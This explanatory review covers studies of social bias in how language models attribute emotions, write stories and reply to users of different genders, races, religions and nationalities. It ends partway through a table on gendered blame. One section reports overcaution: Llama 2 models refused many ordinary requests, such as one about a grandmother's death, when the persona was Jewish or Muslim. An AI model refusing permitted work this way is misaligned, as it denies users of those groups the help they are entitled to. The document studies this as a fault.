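# Bias in emotional text written by language models, and how it is reduced at each stage of development

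## Emotional text, social bias and the stages of building a language model

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write emotional text, which is text that names, expresses or responds to feelings. Examples include stories, condolence letters, advice and replies to people in distress. The feelings in such text can shift with the gender, race, nationality, religion or age of the person it concerns, even when that person's situation stays the same. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) gave a model the event "When I had a serious argument with a dear person" twice and asked each time for the main emotion. When instructed to answer as a man, the model named anger and wrote in that role about defending himself, but when instructed to answer as a woman, it named sadness and wrote about a distance between the two people.

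Researchers call this task emotion attribution, which means saying what a given person feels in a given situation. The instruction to answer as a man or a woman is a persona prompt. The two inputs make a counterfactual pair because they differ only in the words that mark a person's group. Both describe the same quarrel, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from the words "man" and "woman".

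The choice between anger and sadness affects the rest of a text. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues connect anger with agency and a sense of what one deserves, and sadness with helplessness. An angry character might call back and demand an apology, for example, while a sad one might wait by the phone. Advice would differ in the same way, depending on which emotion it assumed.

Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or portrays social groups that the situation does not justify. In their survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) also require that the unequal treatment arise from historical and structural differences in power. Testing a model's output can show the difference in treatment, but its cause has to be argued separately. Deciding whether the situation justifies a difference also takes judgement. For example, a condolence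 letter to a Muslim family may rightly mention different rites from a letter to a Catholic family.

"Systematic" matters because models choose their words partly at random. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study of OpenAI's own models, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) sent ChatGPT the same requests with only the user's name changed. One ambiguous request for five project ideas sometimes produced education projects and sometimes engineering projects, in proportions that varied with the name. When the researchers replaced "5" with "some", the difference between the names disappeared. A single pair of answers is therefore very weak evidence of bias, which has to be measured over many answers to many pairs of requests.

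### Three places where bias can enter

In the quarrel example, the bias is about a person the text describes, who may never see it. Bias of this kind also appears in the feelings a model attributes to characters in a story, the subject of a reference letter or a client in a case note.

Bias can also appear in the tone a model takes towards the user. Two people may describe the same problem, for example, and one may receive more warmth or more blame than the other. The model may know the user's name from an earlier chat, or their background from something they mentioned. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness to the user first-person fairness, and contrast it with fairness to people whom a system ranks, such as loan applicants. Many people could be affected. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in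 February 2026. In it, 10% of respondents, and one in five of those under 30, said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

When a user asks for a story, the user's name may change what happens to the characters. Across ordinary English requests, Eloundou and colleagues found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of answer pairs. Open-ended tasks such as story writing had the highest rates. On story writing, the oldest model they tested, ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, averaged above 2%. These ratings came from an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. They agreed closely with human ratings for gender, but less closely for race.

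Finally, bias can appear in how a model interprets what someone feels. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, collected tweets from Los Angeles and scored each for features of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own regular grammar. Annotators then marked the emotions in 875 of them. For tweets with many dialect features, the standard was the judgements of African American speakers of the dialect alone. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly marked 25% of the tweets without anger as angry in General American English and 60% in the dialect. GPT-based models also falsely detected anger more than twice as often in the dialect.

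Profanity seems to explain part of this. Labels from the models and from annotators outside the group followed the dialect's profane features more closely than the speakers' own labels did. Among friends, an apparent insult is often banter. The speakers' labels, used as the standard, came from three people and covered tweets from 2010 to 2014, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size.

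Like dialect, the social group specified in a prompt can trigger bias. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which Meta's Llama 3.1 had to name the emotion in a short scenario from the viewpoint of a member of a given group. Its accuracy was lower for underrepresented groups. When it took the viewpoint of a physically disabled person, it labelled 26.5% of all emotions "frustration".

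When a model misreads someone's emotion, the error affects everything it writes afterwards. Suppose someone makes a rueful joke about a bad week, and the model mistakes it for anger and urges calm. The reply addresses a feeling the person did not have, and changing its tone would not fix that. But the reply may be polite, so a developer who measures only politeness or warmth would miss the error.

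However, a model that recognizes emotion well does not necessarily express it well in writing. Jafari, Lefever and Hoste (2026), in *Disentangling Emotion Understanding and Generation in Large Language Models*, had five models remove the emotion from short transcripts and then add a specified emotion. Human annotators judged which emotion the rewritten text conveyed. Measures of recognition and of the models' self-consistency correlated at 95% on average, but the score for writing correlated with them at only 73%. The sample of models was small and the study did not compare social groups, but the result is a good reason to test recognition and writing separately.

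Work on emotional support also uses "bias" in a sense unrelated to social groups. *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies models that rely too heavily on a few familiar comforting strategies, whoever is asking. A model that reassures everybody, including people who need practical advice, gives poor support but treats groups alike. It would show social bias if it reassured women and gave men practical advice about the same problem. Correcting the overuse of some strategies would not necessarily remove such a difference, and a paper on "bias mitigation" in supportive dialogue may address only the overuse.

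### Two kinds of harm

One kind of harm is a demeaning or narrowing portrayal, which does not require hostile language. Gallegos and colleagues cite a model that replies "I'm sorry to hear that" to a user who has written "I'm an autistic dad". The reply is kind, but it assumes that autism is a misfortune. A sentiment score, a number for how positive or negative a text is, would have trouble detecting that assumption. Portrayals become narrow through repetition. One story in which a woman weeps after a quarrel is unremarkable, but if nearly every such story goes that way, the model's fiction rarely shows women responding with anger.

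The other kind is worse service, where the model misreads one group's feelings more often or gives its members thinner or colder replies. Gallegos and colleagues also class this as representational harm, along with stereotypes and slurs, and use "allocational harm" for the loss of resources or opportunities, such as a job. For emotional text, it is more practical to separate portrayal from service because they need different tests. Detecting a narrowed portrayal requires looking across many texts, while poor service can be found by comparing a reply with what the person needed.

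Users can't easily notice either harm because each sees only the reply to their own message. In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who use AI for emotional support. Those who perceived more bias, such as prejudiced assumptions about their gender or culture, trusted the system less. The survey measured only opinions, and only once, so it doesn't show whether the replies were biased or whether distrust made people quicker to suspect bias.

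### How a model comes to write a reply

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then changes the weights so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this for up to trillions of tokens.

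That procedure does not distinguish how people grieve from how novelists usually write about grief. If women in the text cry after quarrels more often than men, "cried" becomes more probable after "she" and less probable after "he". Training can also amplify patterns in the data. Gallegos and colleagues point to the choice of what to optimise, because a program that rewards overall accuracy and weighs every example equally will tend to favour the majority. At this stage a developer can remove text, change how much each part counts, or add copies in which words for social groups are swapped, such as "she" for "he", a method known as counterfactual data augmentation. The developer can also add a penalty for unequal treatment to the training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve.

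A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a person. Fine-tuning trains it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with good answers. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned models on supportive dialogues. Each example contained the conversation so far, some background on the person's problem and emotion, and a reply labelled with the comforting strategy it used. Whoever assembles such a set decides which people appear in it, what troubles they have and how warm a reply each person gets. The developer can also train only some of the model's weights.

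Preference training uses comparisons or ratings of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, people or a scoring program rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, without a separate scoring model. The developer controls who rates the answers, what instructions they follow and what earns a reward. The raters' misreadings can also enter the training. In the tweets that Dorn and colleagues studied, annotators from outside the group saw more disgust in strongly dialectal tweets than the dialect's speakers did. A reward based on such ratings would teach the model the same error.

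Preference training can also reduce bias. Across four models and a range of tasks, Eloundou and colleagues found that biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller in the final versions than in the versions before reinforcement learning. For example, before reinforcement learning, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered "What is 44:4" with a remark about adults and infants when the user's name was Melissa, and with one about chromosomes when it was Anthony. The final model answered 11 for both names. These results are encouraging for emotional text, but the researchers measured gender stereotypes in everyday chatbot tasks on models from 2024, and did not measure warmth, empathy or blame.

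Decoding happens after training. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the program uses a rule to pick a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Other rules draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less frequent.

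The decoding rule can turn a small difference in probability into a complete difference in output. If a model gives anger 45% and sadness 40% for a man, and the reverse for a woman, random drawing would produce similar mixtures of the two emotions for both. Greedy decoding would produce anger for the man and sadness for the woman every time. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used greedy decoding, a common choice because it makes results repeatable, so the size of the gap they observed depends partly on that rule.

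A developer can change the decoding rule, lower the probability of particular tokens, generate several drafts and keep one, or rewrite the finished text. They can also change the activations, the intermediate numbers the model uses to compute the probabilities, by adding or removing a direction called a steering vector. This changes the output without retraining.

### What a company using someone else's model can still reach

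Most organisations that offer a supportive chatbot did not pretrain the model behind it. Their options for reducing bias depend on whether they call a hosted model over the internet or have a copy of its weights.

| Point of change | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original pretraining | No | No, though further training on new text is possible |
| Fine-tuning and preference training | Only where the provider offers them | Yes |
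| Activations | No | Yes |
| Decoding | Usually a few settings, such as temperature | Yes, down to the probability of a single token |
| Prompt, choice among drafts, rewriting | Yes | Yes |

Working directly with a model's weights does not necessarily require a large laboratory. Zhou and colleagues ran their fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on two data-centre graphics processors, with models of seven and eight billion weights. A company with only hosted access has fewer tools, but it still writes the prompt, so it decides whether to give the model a user's name, age or religion. The user's message will still carry their dialect, whatever the prompt contains.

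## The emotions models give to people of different groups

The quarrel "with a dear person" came from the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions (ISEAR), a questionnaire study published in the 1990s. About 3,000 people from 37 countries, mostly students, described situations in which they had felt anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness or shame. A woman reported the quarrel and said she had felt anger, so the model that named sadness for a woman was wrong in her case.

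Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used 7,586 of these events to test whether such mistakes follow a pattern. They tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral, and OpenAI's GPT-4. Each model received every event six times, once as a man and once as a woman under each of three persona prompts. The prompts began "You are", "Adopt the identity of" and "Take the role of", so that the results would not depend on a single phrasing. The models had to answer with one emotion but could choose any word. This produced 227,580 answers. The researchers removed answers longer than one word and merged variants such as "angry" and "anger", which left 212,936 answers and 471 different words.

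### Anger for men, sadness for women

The models assigned anger to men 13,173 times and to women 7,042 times. They assigned sadness to men 6,886 times and to women 10,635 times. They also assigned pride to men more than twice as often as to women, and assigned joy and fear more often to women.

The size of the gap varied widely between models. The largest Llama 2 gave anger to men 3,270 times and to women 645 times, a ratio of about five to one. The figures for GPT-4 were 1,607 and 878, while Mistral-7B had a smaller gap, with 3,109 and 2,608. The gap had the same direction in all five models for anger, sadness, pride, joy and fear, but not for shame, which the smallest Llama 2 gave more often to women and the other four gave more often to men. A test of one emotion in one model can therefore be misleading about other emotions and models.

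Models also often assigned men and women the same emotion for the same event, which these totals don't show. When a model assigned anger to a man, it also assigned anger to a woman for the same event 53% of the time. In the remaining cases, it often assigned women sadness, fear, hurt or betrayal. When models assigned sadness to a woman and a different emotion to a man, the man's emotion was often anger, disappointment or frustration.

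Sometimes the emotion was the same for both genders and the stereotype appeared only in the reasons. When given one respondent's description of discovering "that one has only thought of oneself", GPT-4 named surprise for both the woman and the man. It attributed the woman's surprise to society's expectation that women are nurturing, and the man's to a gap between his conduct and his values. A count of emotion labels would miss this difference, although the characters would differ considerably in a story based on those explanations.

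### Stereotype or real difference?

The models may have learned a real difference in how men and women react. To check, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues restricted the middle-sized Llama 2 to the survey's seven emotions and compared its answers with the emotions respondents had reported. They used two standard measures, recall and precision. Recall for anger is the share of events reported as anger that the model also labelled as anger, and precision is the share of its anger labels that were correct.

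| Emotion and persona | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, man | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Anger, woman | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Sadness, man | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Sadness, woman | 0.98 | 0.46 |

Answering as a man, the model found nearly all the anger, but about half of its anger labels were wrong. Answering as a woman, it missed half the anger and labelled many other feelings as sadness. The researchers conclude that the model was applying a stereotype. The evidence for this is good for these events, because if the model had learned how men and women really respond to them, its errors would not lean so heavily towards anger for men and sadness for women.

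However, the comparison cannot show whether men get angry more often than women in daily life. Survey respondents were asked for situations matching each of the seven emotions, so the data contain almost equal numbers of events for each one, regardless of how often respondents usually felt it. The data can therefore be used only to test whether a model assigns the right emotion to an event. The comparison also covered only one model. Even if men and women do differ in how often they get angry, whether a model should reproduce that difference is a separate question.

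### Nationality

Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025), in *From Anger to Joy*, ran a similar test on Llama 3.2, Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemma 2, using 110 nationalities, 22 from each of five United Nations regions. The models gave more shame to Asia-Pacific personas, more fear, joy and disappointment to African ones, more embarrassment and regret to Western European ones, and more frustration and disgust to Eastern European ones. Most of these differences were statistically significant, but not every model showed every pattern.

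The explanations again revealed more than the labels. For a "heated discussion with spouse concerning new house", Llama 3.2 mostly used culture to explain the emotions of the Chinese and Indian personas, but not those of the American persona. It gave the Chinese persona shame and cited Confucian values of family unity. It gave the Indian persona frustration and remarked that heated discussions would be common in India because of family expectations. It gave the American persona anxiety about how the argument might affect the relationship.

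When the researchers specified gender as well as nationality, they found the same pattern as before: the models gave men more anger and shame, women more sadness and fear, and both about equal joy. These models were newer than Llama 2, so the association had persisted across at least one generation of models.

The same study compared the models' answers with those of respondents from 16 countries. Accuracy for joy was at least 85% in every country. For anger it ranged from 33% for Sweden to 66% for Malawi, and for shame from 20% for Australia and the United States to 65% for Malawi. A country's score depends on both how well the model plays that nationality and how hard that country's events are to interpret, so Sweden's low score for anger does not by itself show that the models misunderstand Swedes.

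*Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026) separated the effect of the persona's nationality from the effect of the event's country of origin. The study took 350 ISEAR events from each of 15 countries and had six models attribute an emotion to every event as a person from each of the 15. GPT-4o's average accuracy varied only from 72% to 75% across persona nationalities, but from 62% (China) to 80% (Austria and Malawi) across the countries the events came from. Playing a Chinese person raised GPT-4o's accuracy on Chinese events to 67%, still below its average for every other country. The matching persona did not help Mistral, which scored 45% on Chinese events as a Chinese person and 48% as a Brazilian.

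If a model misreads events from China whichever nationality it plays, then removing a user's nationality from the prompt will not make it read them better, and adding it will help only a little. The model may misread these events partly because the survey's organisers translated the original accounts into English. Some respondents may also have written less clearly or in less detail than others.

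Models can also stereotype a group with little change in accuracy, so a developer who tracks only accuracy could miss the bias. Turdubaeva and Lee found that shame made up a higher proportion of the emotions models gave to Chinese personas, even though the persona hardly changed the overall score.

### Religion, and refusals to answer

Religion makes it harder to say which differences count as bias, because religious traditions teach people how to regard grief, anger or gratitude. *Divine LLaMAs* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on the ISEAR events using 19 personas: devout, practising and merely cultural versions of a Jew, a Catholic, a Protestant, a Muslim, a Buddhist and a Hindu, plus one non-religious person.

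All the models tended to give Buddhists compassion, however observant the persona was. Llama 2 models gave a great deal of shame to Jews, and more sorrow to Catholics than to Protestants. For Jews, a smaller Llama 3 model often answered "kvetch", a word of Yiddish origin for complaining. For Hindus, Llama 2 commonly produced "ahimsa", the principle of nonviolence, which is not an emotion, and Llama 3 mainly produced "krodha", which means wrath.

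That last pair is the best evidence that these answers do not come from an understanding of Hindu life, because two generations of the same model family gave nearly opposite answers to the same events. More likely, the word "Hindu" makes Sanskrit terms more probable, and the model produces one largely regardless of the situation. A story written this way would sound culturally informed, but every Hindu character in it would have the same inner life.

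Some models refused many requests involving certain groups. The middle-sized Llama 2 refused 56% of requests when the persona was Jewish and 32% when it was Muslim, but almost none when it was non-religious. The events were ordinary, such as a grandmother's death. The model probably refused because safety training led it to treat any mention of these groups as a warning sign. This makes the service worse, because a user who wants a story about a grieving Jewish family may be refused.

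Refusals have become rarer. The smaller Llama 3 refused between 7% and 8% of requests for Jewish and Muslim personas, and the larger one well under 0.1%. GPT-4o refused none, and the emotions it gave differed only slightly between religions, except for Buddhists. But in the study by Kamruzzaman and colleagues, the later Llama 3.2 still refused 6.0% of requests for Asia-Pacific nationalities and 3.3% to 3.8% for other regions. For a North Korean persona, it even refused an event about the joy of a father coming home after a long illness.

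### Race, income, education and disability

ISEAR does not cover race, so the evidence here comes from a different kind of test. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* used GPT-4o to write 20 short scenarios for each of 135 emotion words without using the word itself. The largest version of Llama 3.1 then completed a sentence such as "As a woman, I think the emotion involved in this situation is". The persona judges the situation and may not be the person in it.

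With no persona, the model gave the exact word 15% of the time and the right broad family, such as anger or joy, 87% of the time. It was less accurate with female, Black, low-income and less educated personas than with male, white, high-income and highly educated ones. With Black personas, it often labelled sadness as anger, with an accuracy of about 76%, compared with 81% for white personas. With low-income female personas, it often labelled other emotions as fear, with an accuracy of 46% to 48%, compared with 53% to 57% for the other personas. With low-income Black female personas, it showed both tendencies and had the lowest accuracy overall. A high income reduced the combined effect.

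Models playing Asian personas replaced many negative emotions with shame, a result similar to that of the nationality tests. Models playing Hindu personas replaced them with guilt, which differs from the religion study's findings of wrath and nonviolence. The main result on disability, described earlier, is that models playing a physically disabled person strongly tended to give frustration as the emotion regardless of the situation.

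The researchers then gave 60 people one scenario for each emotion word and asked them to choose among six emotions. Black participants, like the model's Black personas, were more likely to read fear as anger. Women, like its female personas, were more likely to read anger as fear. Both tendencies were stronger in the people than in the model. The model may therefore be reproducing a real difference in how groups interpret the same text.

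That interpretation is uncertain because only 16 participants were Black. Also, the "correct" answer was whichever emotion GPT-4o had been told to write about, so a group that answered differently may still have understood the scenario sensibly. The dialect tweets posed the same problem.

Emojis provide a smaller piece of evidence on race. In *Digital Skin, Digital Bias*, Li, Meka and colleagues (2026) examined embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents a symbol, in four small models. They tested whether skin tone affected how close emojis of people at work lay to approving and disapproving emojis. In Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, emojis with lighter skin lay closer to the approving ones, and in Mistral those with darker skin did. On another test, which used lists of words, the results for Llama and Mistral were reversed. Because the results depend so much on the choice of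 test, they are weak evidence of which feelings a model would give a Black or white character in a story.

### Men and women in generated stories

Naming one emotion is an artificial task, and a story gives a model many more ways to treat characters differently. Xu and Wang (2025), in *From Individuals to Interactions*, had six models write stories with one male and one female character, such as a couple planning their careers or teammates arguing before a presentation. The 1,440 prompts each included a picture. They counted the emotion words attached to each character, then repeated the test without pictures.

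| Model | Average difference in emotion words, with picture | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.2 more for the woman | 1.4 more for the woman |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 3.0 more for the woman | 4.1 more for the woman |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.0 more for the woman | 3.9 more for the woman |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.5 more for the woman | 1.0 more for the woman |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 more for the woman | 1.4 more for the woman |
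| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.6 more for the man | 4.1 more for the man |

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the largest gap in emotion words, in the opposite direction from the other models. It also described men with a larger share of warm traits than women, by 3 to 4 percentage points, while the other five models favoured women by about 3 to 8 points. Xu and Wang suggest that Gemini may have overcorrected for stereotypes, especially in workplace settings. Part of the difference in emotion words may simply be because Gemini made the man the subject of about one more sentence per story, and a character who appears more often gets more words of every kind.

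The gaps are small compared with the ordinary variation between characters within a story. In another test of four of the models, two characters of the same gender differed by about 14 emotion words on average, and a man and a woman by about 17. A reader could not detect the additional three-word difference in one story, but it would add up over thousands.

Other measures did not follow the usual stereotype either. All six models made the woman the main character more often than the man, GPT-4o most of all. But GPT-4o was slightly more likely to give the man both strengths and faults, so its women might be flatter characters than its men even when they drive the plot.

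In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) specified a trait and let the model decide the characters' genders. Five models wrote about 148,000 simple children's stories, some with no required trait and others with traits such as "over-emotional" or "emotionally suppressed". The researchers then counted gendered names and words.

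When no trait was specified, about 72% of the gendered words in GPT-4o's stories were male. Specifying a trait that psychologists class as stereotypically feminine, such as empathy, lowered the share to about 61% on average, while a stereotypically masculine trait, such as assertiveness, raised it to about 76%. The count covers the whole story and does not identify which character had the trait.

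Larger models followed the stereotypes more closely. The direction of the shift matched the psychological literature in about 65% of cases for GPT-4o and for the largest of three DeepSeek models, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The smallest DeepSeek model scored 51%, and its stories were also nearly balanced between male and female when no trait was specified. But human raters gave that model the lowest marks for quality and for expressing the requested trait, so it may seem fairer partly because it followed the prompt less well.

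### Sexual and gender minorities, and reference letters

A story can treat a character sympathetically and still give a narrow picture of the character's group. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a small Llama 2. They first asked the models and 97 people how society views seven groups, including nonbinary people, bisexuals, lesbians and gay men. The scales covered warmth, such as kindness, and competence, such as confidence. GPT and Llama gave more positive scores overall than the people did, but placed the groups in much the same relative positions, with nonbinary people rated poorly.

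The researchers then asked for descriptions and stories, and looked for words that were unusually common in text about one group. Words about struggle appeared often for nonbinary people, bisexuals and lesbians. One nonbinary character "often felt misunderstood", and villagers called a bisexual character a threat to their morals. The researchers had asked only for a story about such a person, without mentioning prejudice.

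The sample was small (50 texts per group), and the counts of warm and competent words in the stories were less consistent than the survey answers. Still, a model can rate a group fairly generously on a questionnaire and then write mostly about that group's pain.

A flattering reference letter can still hurt a candidate's chances. Turdubaeva and Lee cite 2023 work by Wan and colleagues, who found that models described women as "warm" and men as "role models" in such letters. Both are compliments, but an employer choosing a manager may prefer the role model. Five of Xu and Wang's six models also portrayed women as warmer, although these were fictional characters, not job candidates.

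### Newer models and untested cases

The clearest improvement in newer models is that they refuse less often. GPT-4o also showed encouragingly small differences in the emotions it gave to people of different religions. But it followed gender stereotypes in children's stories more closely than the smaller models did, so a model that shows little bias on one task may show more on another. Few studies have run the same test on successive generations of one model, which is needed to distinguish real progress from the effects of a change in method.

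The newest models in these studies date from early 2025, so the results may not hold for the models in use at the end of 2026. All the prompts were in English, including those about people from China, Brazil or Zambia. Turdubaeva and Lee cite several studies of emotion across languages and cultures, but none of the studies covered here repeated the gender, religion or story tests in another language. The story tests varied gender and sexuality, but not race, religion or disability. A developer whose product writes fiction in Hindi, or about disabled characters, would have to run the comparison themselves.

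## How replies and messages change with the reader's identity

The tests so far measured the feelings that models attribute to other people. A model's tone towards its reader can also vary, which matters most when the reader is in distress. In *Can AI Relate*, an early audit of replies to such readers, Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) collected 12,513 posts from 26 mental-health forums on Reddit, where most people use pseudonyms, and had GPT-4 answer a sample of them.

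Their empathy score covered three aspects of a reply: whether it expressed warmth or concern, showed understanding of the person's feelings, and explored feelings the person had not described. Classifiers rated each aspect from 0 (none) to 2 (strong).

### Real posts and altered posts

People rarely state their race in such posts, so GPT-4 also guessed it from the text. One researcher labelled 100 posts by hand, and the labels matched GPT-4's guesses about race 94% of the time. The audit then compared replies to posters whom GPT-4 took to be Black (253), Asian (58) or White (47), and to 520 whose race it could not guess.

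GPT-4's replies showed 2% to 15% less empathy to Black posters, and 5% to 17% less to Asian posters, than to White posters or those of unknown race, depending on the prompt and the measure. The researchers found no such differences for gender or age. Replies from Reddit users had a similar gap, with 12% less empathy to Asian posters than to White ones. With one prompt, that gap was 17% in GPT-4's replies.

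Gabriel and colleagues also tried changing only the writer's identity. They took 11 posts that gave no sign of it and added either a plain statement, such as "I am a 32yo Black woman", or a hint, such as a mention of natural hair. GPT-4's average empathy score was 0.53 for the unaltered posts and ranged only from 0.47 to 0.55 for the altered ones. It was lowest for women who said they were Black and highest for women who said they were White. Among men the order was reversed, with 0.52 for Black men and 0.49 for White men.

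The two results can both be right. Real posts differ in subject and wording as well as in the writer's race. GPT-4 could recognize a Black poster only from clues in the post, and a post about racism, for example, may draw a different reply than one about insomnia would, whoever writes it. The audit therefore shows which people received less empathy, but not whether race was the cause.

Altering a post isolates the effect of a stated identity, but it leaves out the dialect, subjects and experiences that often go with that identity. This test was also small and designed to detect a moderate difference, so it could easily miss a gap of a few per cent. It included no Asian personas. Finding out whether a group gets worse service requires real messages, although altered ones are still needed to find the cause.

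A model can also be warm on average and still treat groups unequally. Two clinical psychologists rated replies to 50 posts without being told which replies GPT-4 had written, and they rated GPT-4's replies as warmer than those of Reddit users.

### When a model treats identity as the cause of distress

Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAIssionate Other*, repeated the altered-post test on a much larger scale. They used 1,307 social media posts, most of which expressed suicidal thoughts or described self-harm, and left out any that already mentioned the writer's identity. They then added "I'm [identity]" to the start of each post. Nine identities were marginalized, such as gay, Black, Muslim or disabled, and four were majority identities, such as straight or White. Six models answered every version under two system prompts, producing about 250,000 replies.

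Some versions said only "I'm a student" or "I'm a teacher", and others added nothing. The student and teacher versions were controls, since a model might respond differently to any personal detail. Without them, a change caused by the extra sentence could be mistaken for a reaction to the person being gay or Muslim.

The models recognized the risk of suicide, pointed to crisis services and refused to engage at similar rates for marginalized and majority identities. However, when a writer disclosed a marginalized identity, several models more often blamed the distress on hardship related to that identity, although the post made no such connection. For example, if a gay man wrote about an impossible workload, such a reply might console him about how exhausting it is to face rejection.

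Goel and colleagues call this "compassionate othering", a term from research on medical students who explained a refugee patient's circumstances mainly through migration. The empathy score that Gabriel and colleagues used probably wouldn't detect it, because the reply is warm and appears to interpret the person's feelings. The reply might even score higher than one that discussed only the workload.

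Ignoring identity would be a poor remedy, since discrimination harms people's mental health and some users will want to talk about it. The researchers recommend that a model ask before connecting a person's identity with their distress. They relied on an LLM judge, GPT-5-nano, to measure this behaviour, and they did not find the effect in every model.

### Age, culture and gender in combination

Real users have an age, a gender and a culture at the same time. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025) built user personas by combining eight cultural regions, four genders and six age bands. Each category could also be left blank, which gave 9 × 5 × 7 = 315 personas. For each persona, the study gave Llama 3, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 events from the ISEAR survey, presented as if that user had described them.

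To test how well the model understood emotions, the researchers hid any emotion words in the event and asked it to name the emotion. They used a dictionary to convert the answer into intensities for eight basic emotions, so that "ashamed" became 0.72 for sadness and 0.44 for disgust. To test how well it responded, they asked it to reply to the user and rated the reply on the same three aspects of empathy, and the same scale of 0 to 2, as Gabriel and colleagues.

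They measured the effect of each attribute in two ways:

- Alone: the score when the persona contains only that attribute, minus the score with no persona.
- In combination: the score when the persona contains that attribute and others, minus the score with the same other attributes but without it.

An attribute's effect often differed depending on whether it was given alone or with others. When Llama 3 was told only that the user was 55 or older, its score for exploring feelings fell by 0.667, a large drop on a two-point scale. When the persona also included gender and culture, adding the same age lowered the score by only 0.003. The average effect of culture on warmth fell from 0.25 alone to 0.03 in combination. Some very small effects changed direction. Being male slightly lowered the anger that Llama 3 perceived when gender was the only attribute, but slightly raised it in combination.

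The different baselines probably explain part of this. When an attribute is tested alone, the reply is compared with one written for no persona, so the measured effect includes any change caused by giving the model a persona at all. When attributes are tested in combination, both replies are written for a persona, so that general effect cancels out. A developer who tests "elderly user" against a blank prompt may therefore overestimate how much age matters for users whose profiles contain several details.

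When Malik and colleagues tested attributes alone, all four models showed less empathy, in both understanding and response, to users from Confucian cultures than to any other group. Llama 3's replies to these users were unusually likely to contain "filial" and "piety". The researchers conclude that for Confucian, African-Islamic and Latin American users, models emphasized the culture at the expense of the emotion. This resembles the mistake Goel and colleagues found, because in both cases the model responds to the user's group and neglects the user's problem.

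A serious weakness is that some models may hardly have used the persona. When the researchers asked each model to state who the user was, DeepSeek-V3's answers closely matched the original description, with an average similarity of 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.65 for GPT-4o mini and 0.68 for Llama 3. Different wording could explain some of the mismatch, but a model that doesn't use the persona will also appear to treat everyone equally, so small gaps in GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 are weak evidence of fairness.

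### Who gets the blame for the same misconduct

People also ask chatbots whether they were in the wrong. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMA-Bench, a test built from 1,298 conflicts in which the user has behaved badly and asks for the model's opinion. In one, the user has secretly listened to a partner's private practice recordings, feels hurt and shut out, and asks whether this reaction is reasonable.

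Language models drafted the conflicts without specifying anyone's gender, and other models checked them for gender cues and realism. The researchers then made two versions of each, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". Some conflicts were intimate, involving money, privacy, emotional blackmail, minor violence or interference with a partner's career. Others were public, such as false accusations or taking credit for a colleague's work.

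Ten models replied, and an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored the replies. In the table, "Full blame" is how often replies placed all the responsibility on the user, and "Empathy" is the share of the reply that showed empathy for the user.

| Model | Full blame, man / woman (intimate) | Empathy, man / woman (intimate) | Extra full blame for men (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% / 67.9% | 9.6% / 15.5% | 2.6 points |
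| GPT-5.2 | 88.2% / 62.6% | 8.9% / 14.7% | 9.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.9% / 66.9% | 13.3% / 24.3% | 11.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% / 66.6% | 13.2% / 23.7% | 10.5 points |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 76.7% / 39.3% | 13.6% / 30.8% | 2.7 points |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 55.7% / 36.7% | 15.2% / 19.7% | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3 | 71.1% / 38.7% | 18.3% / 31.3% | 9.4 points |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.2% / 70.2% | 10.0% / 15.7% | 4.9 points |
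| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.2% / 61.0% | 11.1% / 21.4% | 5.3 points |
| Kimi 2.5 | 95.7% / 88.2% | 3.3% / 9.4% | 1.8 points |

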